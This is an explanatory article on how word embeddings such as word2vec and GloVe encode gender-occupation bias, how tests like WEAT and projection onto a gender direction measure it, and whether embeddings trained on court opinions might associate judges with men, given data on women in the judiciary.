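# Gender-Occupation Bias in Word Embeddings and Its Effects on Legal Text Analysis

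## What is a word embedding, and how does it link jobs with gender?

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer program. Software computes the numbers from a large body of text, called a corpus, so that words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. The lists also reflect links between gender and work. For instance, in an embedding computed from ordinary news articles, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". Gender-occupation bias is a systematic difference in how closely work or occupation words are associated with male and female words.

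Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022) brought the question to legal text in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*. They suggested that court opinions, the texts in which courts explain their decisions, could lead an embedding to associate judges with men, because opinions name their judges and few of those judges have been women. Whether an embedding contains this association, whether the scarcity of women judges caused it, and whether it harms users of legal tools are separate questions that each need their own evidence. Judging that evidence requires a rough understanding of how an embedding's numbers are produced.

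### Words as rows of counts

Word embeddings build on an idea from the 1950s, when linguists including Harris and Firth noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. This is now called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near "garlic", "rice" and "salty", which also appear near "spinach" and "chard", will guess that it is a leafy green.

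A program can make the same guess by counting. It goes through the corpus and tallies the words that appear within a few words of each occurrence of a given word. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin use, "pie" appears near "digital" 5 times, "data" 1,683 times and "computer" 1,670 times. For "information" the counts are 5, 3,982 and 3,325, and for "cherry" they are 442, 8 and 2. Each word's counts form a vector, a list of numbers that one can also picture as an arrow in space.

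The usual way to compare two such arrows is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is large when both words have high counts in the same places. Dividing by the two lengths stops common words from looking similar to everything just because their counts are high. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and -1 for opposite ones. With the counts above, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

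Raw count rows are unwieldy because they have one entry for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and most entries are zero. Word2vec and GloVe, the two methods used in most research on gender in embeddings, produce much shorter rows, typically a few hundred numbers, nearly all nonzero.

### How word2vec and GloVe learn

Word2vec is a software package that Google released in 2013. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes the version relevant here, skip-gram with negative sampling. It trains by guessing which words appear near a given word, and keeps the word vectors it learns in the process rather than storing a table of counts.

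Training starts by giving every word two random vectors, one for its role as the word in the middle of the window and one for its role as a neighbour (its context vector). Suppose the program reaches "nurse" in the sentence "the nurse said she would testify". It takes "nurse" and "she" as a real pair. It then draws some number *k* of words at random from the vocabulary, perhaps "turbine" and "lemon", and pairs them with "nurse" as fakes. For each pair it computes the dot product of the two vectors and converts it into a probability that the pair is real, using the function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally it shifts all the vectors involved by a small amount, in the direction that increases

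$$\log\sigma(w\cdot c)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-w\cdot n_i)$$

where *w* is the vector of "nurse", *c* the context vector of "she" and each *nᵢ* the context vector of a fake neighbour. The real pair moves closer together and the fake pairs move apart. After many millions of such steps the program discards the guessing game and keeps the word vectors. At no point does anyone label a word as a job or as male or female.

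The result depends on a few settings. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 fakes per real pair useful for small corpora and as few as 2 to 5 enough for large ones. They drew the fakes in proportion to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, which worked better than plain frequency. A wide window favours words that belong to the same topic over words that could replace each other in a sentence. Jurafsky and Martin report that with 2 words on each side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts", Harry Potter's school, are other fictional schools, while with 5 words on each side they are "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". For their corpus of more than 12 million American opinions, Matthews and colleagues used vectors of 300 numbers, 10 fakes per pair and a wide window of 10 words.

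GloVe, short for Global Vectors, does the counting first. One pass through the corpus gives a table in which *Xᵢⱼ* is the number of times words *i* and *j* occur within the same window. The program then looks for vectors that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i\cdot w_j+b_i+b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

The dot product of two word vectors, plus one adjustable number *b* for each word, should come close to the logarithm of the pair's co-occurrence count. The weight *f* is small for rare pairs and levels off at 1, which keeps very frequent pairs from dominating. GloVe trains quickly because it reads the corpus only once. Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024) chose it for this reason in *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, where they needed a separate embedding for each of 139 American appeals judges.

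### What the vectors approximate

The guessing game looks quite unlike counting, and for a while it was unclear what quantity word2vec was fitting. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that it was a familiar one, pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}$$

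Here #(w,c) is the number of times *c* occurs in the window of *w*, #(w) and #(c) are the totals for each word, and |D| is the total number of pairs in the corpus. PMI is 0 when the words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when they occur together less often.

The argument is short. Over the whole corpus a given pair comes up as a real pair #(w,c) times. It also comes up as a fake, on average $k\cdot\#(w)\cdot\#(c)/|D|$ times. If the dot product *w·c* can take any value, the training objective is at its highest when $e^{w\cdot c}$ equals the first number divided by the second, the odds that the pair is real. Taking logarithms gives

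$$w\cdot c=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

If one matrix holds all the word vectors and another holds all the context vectors, their product is the table of PMI values with the constant log *k* subtracted from every cell. Expressing a matrix as the product of two smaller ones is called factorising it, so the usual summary is that skip-gram "implicitly factorises a shifted PMI matrix".

It does so only approximately. The proof lets every dot product vary independently. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out that this requires vectors at least as long as the vocabulary, though later work loosened the condition. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words. With one fake pair for each real pair, their trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4% at 100 numbers per word and by 7.4% at 1,000. The errors fall mostly on rare pairs, because the objective penalizes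 errors on frequent pairs more.

GloVe gives a similar result. According to earlier work described in *Why So Down?* (2019), its *b* terms closely track how frequent each word is. Removing the effect of word frequency from a log count leaves a variant of PMI. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) therefore treats both methods as related to the same matrix. This helps in studying gender because one can trace an association from the text to the vectors by hand.

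### Nurse and engineer

An invented corpus contains 1,000,000 word-neighbour pairs. "He" is the neighbour in 40,000 of them and "she" in 10,000, an imbalance one would expect in text that is mostly about men. "Nurse" and "engineer" each have 1,000 neighbours. By chance, each job would have "he" as a neighbour 1,000 × 40,000 / 1,000,000 = 40 times and "she" 10 times. Base-2 logarithms keep the numbers round.

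| Pair | Count | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, he | 40 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| nurse, she | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| engineer, he | 80 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| engineer, she | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | -1 |

"Nurse" occurs near "he" twice as often as near "she", but PMI still associates it with "she", because "she" is rare in this corpus and occurs near "nurse" more often than expected from its overall frequency. Subtracting the PMI with "he" from the PMI with "she" gives +1 for "nurse" and -2 for "engineer". Skip-gram would reproduce these differences if the fit were perfect, because the shift by log *k* lowers both values equally and cancels in the subtraction.

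The derivation above leaves out the 3/4 power that word2vec applies when choosing fakes. "He" is four times as common as "she" in this corpus, but the program would draw it as a fake only about 2.8 times as often, so the correction for frequency is incomplete. The two differences become +0.5 and -2.5. Every job moves half a unit towards "he", but the gap of 3 between the two jobs stays the same. Comparing occupations is therefore safer than saying that a single occupation is male or female in an absolute sense.

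### Association without contact

The table deals with words that appear near each other. But researchers normally measure bias by comparing the word vectors of words like "nurse" and "she", and two word vectors can be similar because the words appear near the same other words, whether or not they ever appear near each other.

Suppose "midwife" never occurs within a window of "she" or "he". For the three neighbours "husband", "child" and "contract", let the PMI values (again invented) be 1, 2 and 0 for "midwife", 2, 1 and 0 for "she", and 0, 1 and 2 for "he". Each row has length √5, so the cosine of "midwife" with "she" is (1×2 + 2×1 + 0×0)/5 = 0.8, and with "he" (1×0 + 2×1 + 0×2)/5 = 0.4. "Midwife" is closer to "she" entirely because of their shared neighbours, "husband" and "child".

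The effect should, if anything, be stronger in short vectors, because a few hundred numbers cannot record every pair separately, so words with similar rows have to share them. This intuition has had a great deal of practical success, but Levy and Goldberg wrote that they knew of no formal proof that skip-gram gives similar words a high dot product.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) observed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex mainly when it is unexpected. Counting such phrases would make nursing look like a man's job, but in the embedding the researchers studied, which others had trained on Google News, "nurse" was closer to the female words. Court opinions pose a different problem because direct evidence is scarce. Ash and colleagues found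 that the median judge in their study had written only 38 sentences containing both a female word and a family word, too few for a precise measure based on counts.

The drawback of this sensitivity is that an embedding alone does not show which passages produced an association. A cosine sums up thousands of indirect connections, whereas a reader can trace a count back to particular sentences and read them.

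### The gender direction

Differences between word vectors carry meaning too. Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "Madrid", minus "Spain", plus "France", lands closer to "Paris" than to any other word, as if the step from a country to its capital were roughly the same arrow everywhere. The step from female to male words behaves similarly, and researchers call that arrow the gender direction. Ash and colleagues compute it by averaging over a set *M* of male words and a set *F* of female words, after scaling each vector to length 1:

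$$g=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M} m-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F} f$$

The association of a word *w* with gender is then cos(*w*, *g*), which is positive for male-leaning words and negative for female-leaning ones. (Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their signs are reversed.) With only "he" and "she" in the sets and all vectors of length 1, the dot product of *w* with *g* is cos(*w*, he) minus cos(*w*, she). For "midwife" above, that is 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the most common measure in this field, compares similar differences across whole sets of words.

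One pair of words would be an unreliable basis because gendered words can have other uses. For example, "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather" can be a verb when applied to regulations. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore calculated the difference between the vectors in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. A single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences.

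They also asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". Sorting the words by whether they lay closer to "she" or to "he" matched the workers on 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The direction therefore captures both kinds of gender association almost equally well. The geometry does not show that "waitress" is gendered by meaning and "sewing" by custom, so a researcher who wants to treat them differently needs another source for that distinction.

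### Static embeddings and contextual models

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. A judge named Virginia and the state of Virginia therefore share a vector that blends the two. Matthews and colleagues reduced this problem by joining common phrases into single units before training, so that "Commonwealth of Virginia" no longer counted as a use of the first name. They did the same for legal Latin such as "pro hac vice" ("for this time only"), whose meaning does not follow from its three words. Contextual models such as BERT compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it, so "judge" gets different vectors in "the judge put on her glasses" and "the judge put on his glasses". This removes much of the blending but makes bias harder to measure, because "judge" no longer has a single vector to compare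 with "he" and "she", and the result depends on which sentences a researcher picks.

### Where legal software uses word vectors

A program that works from embeddings receives the numbers in place of the spelling, so whatever gender association the numbers carry is available to it, whether or not it makes any difference to the output. Matthews and colleagues mention several kinds of legal work that can rest on such vectors:

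- Search: finding opinions relevant to a lawyer's query even when they use different words.
- Classification: sorting documents into categories, such as contracts, crimes or torts.
- Information extraction: picking out parties, motions and other particulars from running text.
- Extraction of outcomes: reading off who won a motion, which many courts do not record party by party in structured form.
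- Question answering: locating the answer to a legal question in the text of past cases.
- Coreference resolution: working out that "Gerald Bostock", "Mr. Bostock" and "he" in *Bostock v. Clayton County* are the same person.

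## How is gender-occupation bias measured, and what did the first tests find?

Researchers tested embeddings of news, web pages and books for gender bias before testing embeddings of court opinions, and the later legal studies adopted many of the same methods. The early tests are all intrinsic measures, which assess the embedding itself, whereas downstream measures assess the output of a system that uses the embedding, such as a search engine.

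### Occupations between "she" and "he"

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with the word2vec embedding that Google had trained on about 100 billion words of news. From its 50,000 most frequent entries, they removed any that contained capitals, digits or punctuation or had 20 or more characters, which left 26,377. They then projected each occupation's vector onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he", measuring how far it extends along that direction. "Homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" fell at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper", "protege" and "philosopher" at the "he" end.

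Ten American crowd workers judged each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their ratings agreed moderately with the occupations' positions in the embedding, with a rank correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. The order of the occupations in a second embedding, which others had trained with GloVe on web pages, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the order in the first, so the pattern does not depend on one corpus or training method.

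Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a single figure for a whole embedding, the average size of the cosine between each neutral word *w* in a set *N* and the gender direction *g*:

$$\mathrm{DirectBias}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\left|\cos(w,g)\right|$$

"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" reports an average absolute cosine of 0.08 between the gender direction and 327 occupation words, and takes this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. However, 0.08 is not far above the average of about 0.05 for two random directions in 300 dimensions, though this is only a rough yardstick because word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions. The order of the occupations along the gender direction is better evidence, because chance would not reproduce it in a second embedding.

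Gender can also make neutral words more similar to each other, which Bolukbasi and colleagues called indirect bias. For example, "receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football". To estimate gender's contribution, they removed the gender component from the vectors for "receptionist" and "softball", rescaled them to length 1 and recomputed their similarity. By this calculation, gender accounted for 67% of the original similarity. The same paper proposed a method meant to remove both kinds of bias.

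### The homemaker analogy

The study is best known for the analogy in its title, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The analogy comes from the same arithmetic as the "Madrid" and "Paris" example. In the Google News embedding, "computer programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" is closest to "homemaker".

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual software never returns a word from the question. It therefore could not complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with "computer programmer", which many people would consider the unbiased answer. When they removed this restriction, the program did return "computer programmer", and it completed "man is to doctor as woman is to x" with "doctor" instead of "gynecologist". These results don't show that the embedding is neutral, because the unrestricted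 program tends to return an input word on any subject. Removing the restriction also reduced accuracy on a standard set of analogies from 74% to 21%, with answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king".

A second objection, raised by Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, is that "man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so subtracting one and adding the other barely changes the starting vector. The answer will usually be a neighbour of "computer programmer", and "homemaker" is one, with a cosine of 0.50 against an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words. The same arithmetic completes "man is to apple as woman is to x" with "apples". Zhang and colleagues concluded that the analogy reflects word similarity, not gender bias. That may go slightly too far, because the small step from "man" to "woman" could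 still determine which neighbour is chosen. The analogy is still poor evidence, and it isn't needed, because "homemaker" is also the most female occupation in the projections, which don't use an analogy solver.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had a second procedure that left less to the choice of question. It started from "she" and "he" alone and searched for pairs of words *x* and *y* whose difference pointed the same way, scoring each pair by

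$$\cos(\text{she}-\text{he},\;x-y)\quad\text{provided that}\quad\|x-y\|\le 1$$

The condition restricts the search to pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, so that the two words are related in meaning. Ten crowd workers judged each of 150 pairs. Seventy-two pairs, such as "queen" and "king", received at least five ratings of gender-appropriate, and 29, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", received at least five ratings of stereotyped. A shorter workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), reported the same exercise on 1,000 pairs, where 21% of the judgments were "stereotyped" and 32% were "nonsensical".

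These counts also depend on settings. When Nissim and colleagues varied the distance limit and the vocabulary size, the formula completed "man is to doctor as woman is to x" with "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" or "woman". The original cut-off of 50,000 words excludes "gynecologist" and "computer programmer" because they are slightly too rare. "Gynecologist" may also reflect who the patients are rather than who the doctors are. Nissim and colleagues accepted that embeddings contain human biases but argued that analogies are a bad way to find them.

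### When the gender pair changes

Projections also have a weakness, because their results can depend on which words are chosen to stand for gender. Zhang and colleagues took the ten pairs that Bolukbasi's group had used, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "gal" and "guy", and scored 320 professions with each pair separately. They measured how well the pairs agreed on whether a profession leaned male or female with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.45 for the difference in cosines, the score used in most of the work described here. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way under all ten pairs.

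By one measure, "surgeon" leans male when the pair is "she" and "he" but female when it is "woman" and "man". The plural "surgeons" leans female even with "she" and "he". Such reversals were not limited to words with scores near zero. In 69% of cases on average, changing the pair moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores across the general vocabulary.

The ten pairs' difference vectors partly share a gender direction. Their average cosine with one another is 0.5, whereas differences between random words average 0.00. But a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so a word can still fall on the male side of one pair's direction and the female side of another's.

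Zhang and colleagues tested one pair at a time. Combining several pairs, as Bolukbasi's group did for their gender direction, should cancel some of the quirks of individual pairs, but the experiment does not show how many. The correlations of 0.51 and 0.81 still hold for "she" and "he", which was one of the more stable pairs. A claim about a single occupation is much less reliable. Someone who reports that "judge" leans male should show that both "judge" and "judges" do so with several gender pairs.

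### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which is based on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) from psychology. In the IAT, people pair words as quickly as they can, and they are faster when the two concepts seem to belong together. Most participants pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with pleasant words. WEAT replaces reaction time with the cosine similarity between word vectors.

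A WEAT needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, of equal size, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. Each target word *w* gets a score for how much closer it is to *A* than to *B*:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The test statistic is the sum of these scores over *X* minus the sum over *Y*. The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

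$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows the steps. Let *X* be "Paul" and "John", *Y* be "Amy" and "Lisa", *A* be the word "office" at (1, 0), and *B* be the word "home" at (0, 1).

| Name | Vector | Cosine with "office" | Cosine with "home" | Score *s* |
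|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| John | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | -0.20 |
| Amy | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Lisa | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | -0.68 |

The male names average 0.24 and the female names -0.24, a difference of 0.48. The four scores have a mean of 0, and their squares add up to 1.0048, so the standard deviation is √(1.0048/4) = 0.50. The effect size is 0.48/0.50, or about 0.96. (Software that divides by three instead of four, as is common for samples, would report 0.83.)

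The permutation test then checks whether the scores are related to the grouping into male and female names. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and counts how often a split gives a larger test statistic than the real one. Here the real statistic is 0.48 - (-0.48) = 0.96. Of the six possible splits of four names, only one, with Paul and Amy against John and Lisa, exceeds this, at 1.76. The p-value is therefore 1/6, or 0.17, which is far from significant even though psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large. Two names on each side are too few, but eight on each side give 12,870 splits, which makes a very small p-value possible.

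Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) noted in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first draft of the study, that the effect size *d* has a maximum of 2. It reaches that maximum when all the words in *X* share one score and all the words in *Y* share another, because the standard deviation is then half the gap between the two scores. The effect size also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so *d* would still be 0.96 if all four scores in the table were a tenth as large. A high *d* means that the scores of the two sets of words barely overlap, but the gap between them can be wide or tiny.

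### Career and family

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to a GloVe embedding of the Common Crawl, a collection of web pages containing 840 billion words, and repeated it on the Google News embedding. They used word lists from published IATs, which limited their freedom to pick words that would give a striking result. Three of their tests concern gender and work or study:

| Comparison | *d*, GloVe on web pages | *d*, word2vec on news | *d*, human IAT |
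|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.81 | 1.89 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics and arts, male and female words | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Science and arts, male and female words | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.47 |

All of these results were statistically significant. The last column is only for context, because IAT effect sizes describe variation among people and WEAT effect sizes describe variation among words. A WEAT effect size of 1.81 therefore does not mean that the embedding is more biased than the roughly 39,000 people who took the IAT.

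Later researchers have applied the career-family test most readily to legal text, but it is broader than a test of gender bias in named jobs. Its career words are "executive", "management", "professional", "corporation", "salary", "office", "business" and "career". Its family words include "home", "parents", "marriage" and "wedding". Only "executive" names a job, so a high score doesn't directly measure bias in words like "judge", "lawyer" or "nurse". A high score is also ambiguous because each name's score is the difference between its closeness to the career words and its closeness to the family words. A large effect could arise because female names are closer to the family words, even if male and female names are equally close to the career words.

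Researchers have used the test widely despite this. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries*, for example, translated the word lists and applied them to embeddings of 82 language editions of Wikipedia and 75 languages from the Common Crawl. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) treats a larger effect size as a sign of a more biased embedding. That reading is unsafe because, as the hand calculation shows, an embedding with gaps a tenth as wide can have the same *d*.

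### Mathematical weaknesses of WEAT

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argued that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their simplest example uses one word in each set. The standard deviation of two scores is half the distance between them, so the effect size *d* is always 2 or -2, however small the difference. The choice of attribute words can then change the direction of the result. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Both results have the maximum effect size and a p-value of 0.

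Their other objection concerns word frequency. In word2vec and GloVe, the length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is, and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose a word has the same PMI with "he" and "she". If "he" is more common than "she", the word's cosine similarities to them will still differ, and it will appear gendered. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, for a single pair of attribute words and an embedding that fits its corpus perfectly, a neutral word scores 0 only if the two attribute words are equally frequent. They thought this mattered little in most corpora, where "man" and "woman" occur about equally often. It is a greater concern in a corpus that is mostly about men, as court opinions probably are. Some of the distortion cancels when a WEAT subtracts one set of targets from the other, but not necessarily all of it.

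They also objected to the p-value. Whether an association is spurious depends on how often the words occurred together in the training text, which the permutation test doesn't account for. The test can show that the split between male and female names is unlikely to be arbitrary, but not that the corpus contained enough text to estimate the vectors well. This is a small concern with 840 billion words but a larger one with the opinions of a single court.

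The career-family finding holds up reasonably well against these objections. The test used eight words in every set, so the automatic result of 2 does not apply. The words came from earlier psychological studies, and two embeddings trained on different texts with different methods produced nearly the same result. The objections are more serious for tests with short or improvised word lists, and for comparisons that treat *d* as an amount of bias.

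As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA). It takes the dot product of a word's vector with a gender direction of length 1, without rescaling the word's vector, which avoids the frequency problem. They expected that changing the gender pair, for example from "man" and "woman" to "king" and "queen", would make little difference. But when Zhang and colleagues tried that swap, the direction of bias changed for 91 of the 320 professions, so RIPA's results still depend on which gender words are chosen.

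WEAT is also a weak guide to harm. According to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), it was first used to show that embeddings reproduce known human associations, and researchers only later used it to predict bias. Caliskan and colleagues found a similar stereotype in Google Translate, which turned two Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse", but they did not trace that output to an embedding.

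### Occupations and the census

For named occupations Caliskan and colleagues designed a separate test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test. It gives each occupation *w* one score, with the female words as *A* and the male words as *B*:

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

They compared the scores of 50 occupations with the percentage of women in each, using American labour statistics for 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. That is a close match for a program that had no access to employment figures. The result is better evidence of gender-occupation bias than the career-family test because every word it scores is an occupation. The objections above also apply less to it, because a distortion that shifts all the scores equally leaves the correlation unchanged, and each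 gender is represented by eight words instead of one. The list includes "lawyer" and "paralegal" but not "judge". The embedding had vectors only for single words, so the researchers had to merge detailed categories such as "chemical engineer" into broader ones such as "engineer".

In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues extended the comparison through time. They averaged the male words into one vector and the female words into another, then scored each occupation by its distance from the male vector minus its distance from the female vector. A positive score means the occupation is closer to the female vector. In the Google News embedding, these scores accounted for 46% of the variation in women's share of occupations in 2015, expressed as log odds. Occupations with about equal numbers of men and women scored close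 to zero. A subset of professional occupations that included "judge" gave a nearly identical correlation, but this does not show where "judge" itself falls.

For the historical part, they used embeddings that other researchers had trained on books and other American texts, one for each decade, and compared those from 1910 to 1990 with census data. The scores correlated with women's share of occupations in every decade, and the relation was stable. A score of -0.05 corresponded to a workforce of about 12% women whichever decade the text came from. The average score for occupations leaned male throughout, but the lean shrank between the 1950s and the 1990s as women entered those occupations.

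The Google News embedding appears to contain stereotypes about occupations as well as facts about who works in them. Garg and colleagues compared its gender scores for occupations with workforce figures and with the crowd ratings of stereotype that Bolukbasi's group had collected. Among the occupations with both kinds of data, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding's scores and the workforce figures for 41%. When both went into one regression, only the ratings remained a significant predictor. Occupations that people rated as more female than their workforce would suggest also tended to score as more female in the embedding, with a correlation of 0.65. These results call for some caution because the two predictors overlap heavily, and the workforce figures are from 2015 while the news articles are from a range of earlier years.

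The extra stereotyping could come from the text, if journalists write about female nurses more than their numbers warrant, or from the training. To try to separate these causes, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained word2vec on Wikipedia and used RIPA to compare each word's gender association in the embedding with the value it would have if the vectors reproduced the corpus counts perfectly. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the association hardly changed, from 0.125 in the corpus to 0.119 in the embedding. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. Negative scores for individual words indicate a female association, which strengthened for "nurse", from -0.190 to -1.047, and weakened slightly for "doctor", from -0.135 to -0.059.

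The exact figures are uncertain because the comparison depends on two constants that the researchers had to approximate. They attribute the result to the effect of shared neighbours described in the first section, which can turn a fairly weak imbalance in the text into a strong association in an embedding.

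## Why might court opinions teach a model that judges are men?

Embeddings of news articles and books roughly track who works in which occupation, so embeddings of court opinions might track who sits as a judge. Matthews and colleagues argued this in one short paragraph, which amounts to four steps:

1. Opinions typically state a judge's full name and judicial title.
2. Women account for only 12.3% of appointments to the federal bench.
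3. Embeddings of ordinary text already contain gender-occupation bias, as Caliskan and colleagues found.
4. Embeddings of court opinions therefore potentially perpetuate the stereotype that judges are men.

Matthews and colleagues suggested only that court opinions might teach a model that judges are men, and they treated this possibility as a reason to test legal embeddings. Their experiments compared male and female words on career, family, sentiment and legal outcomes, but none tested the word "judge" on its own.

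A shortage of women judges cannot by itself make "judge" a male word. Word2vec and GloVe approximate PMI, which adjusts for how common each word is overall. They would therefore associate "judge" with men if men's names were more common near it than in the rest of the corpus, and none of the argument's premises is about the rest of the corpus.

### Women on the bench

The 12.3% figure covers all the judges presidents have appointed since 1789 under Article III of the US Constitution, who hold office for life. ("Title III" in the paper is a mistake.) According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Demography of Article III Judges, 1789-2024*, every Article III judge was a man until Genevieve Cline joined the US Customs Court in 1928. Florence Allen became the first woman on a federal appeals court in 1934, and the number of women judges then grew slowly until the late 1970s. In 1979 alone, 23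 women joined the federal bench, more than doubling the total for the previous 190 years, according to the federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts.

The current bench is much less male-dominated. National Jurist, in *ABA report shows a rise of women in the law*, reported 1,457 sitting Article III judges in August 2024, of whom 67% were men. About a third were women, nearly three times the historical share. Women made up a smaller share of more recent appointees. BIN News, in *Trump Appoints 27 Judges In Second Term* (2026), counted 7 women among the 27 judges Trump had appointed in his second term by early February 2026.

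Federal judges are also a small part of the American judiciary. Matthews and colleagues' corpus covers 1,949 current and historic jurisdictions, including state and territorial courts, but the 12.3% figure leaves out every state judge. An earlier count by the National Association of Women Judges found 17,936 state judges, 32% of them women, or about twelve state judges for each sitting federal judge. The National Women's Law Center's *Call to Prioritize Gender, Racial, and Professional Diversity in State Courts* (2025), a July letter to governors, gives 34% as the average share of women across state courts.

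The share of women is higher on the states' highest courts. Pulley (2026), writing for the Badger Project, a news nonprofit in Wisconsin, counted 143 women among roughly 327 justices on these courts in April 2026, or 44%, up from 38% in 2020. The courts range from six women among seven justices in Wisconsin to one among nine in Mississippi.

High courts' share of the case law in a typical corpus is far larger than their share of judges. More than nine in ten of the state judges in the National Association's count sat in trial courts, many of which publish few opinions.

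However, none of the current figures can simply replace 12.3%, because a corpus also contains the opinions of judges who retired or died long ago. In California, women's share of the bench has risen by 17.8 percentage points since December 2006, according to the Judicial Council of California's *2026 Judicial Demographics Report* (2026). An embedding trained on California opinions from the last fifty years would mostly reflect the earlier bench. The federal record is also an unreliable guide to that earlier bench. Katz (2026), in *The Untold Story of 150 Years of Women in State Judiciaries*, argues that attention to federal judges has obscured a longer history of women on state courts.

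### Which judges the text names

An embedding learns from mentions of judges, and a single appointment can lead to thousands of mentions or almost none. In a corpus that ends in 2020, a man who joined a court in 1985 may have 35 years of opinions, while a woman who joined in 2019 has only one year. Women's share of mentions could therefore be well below their share of appointments in the same period.

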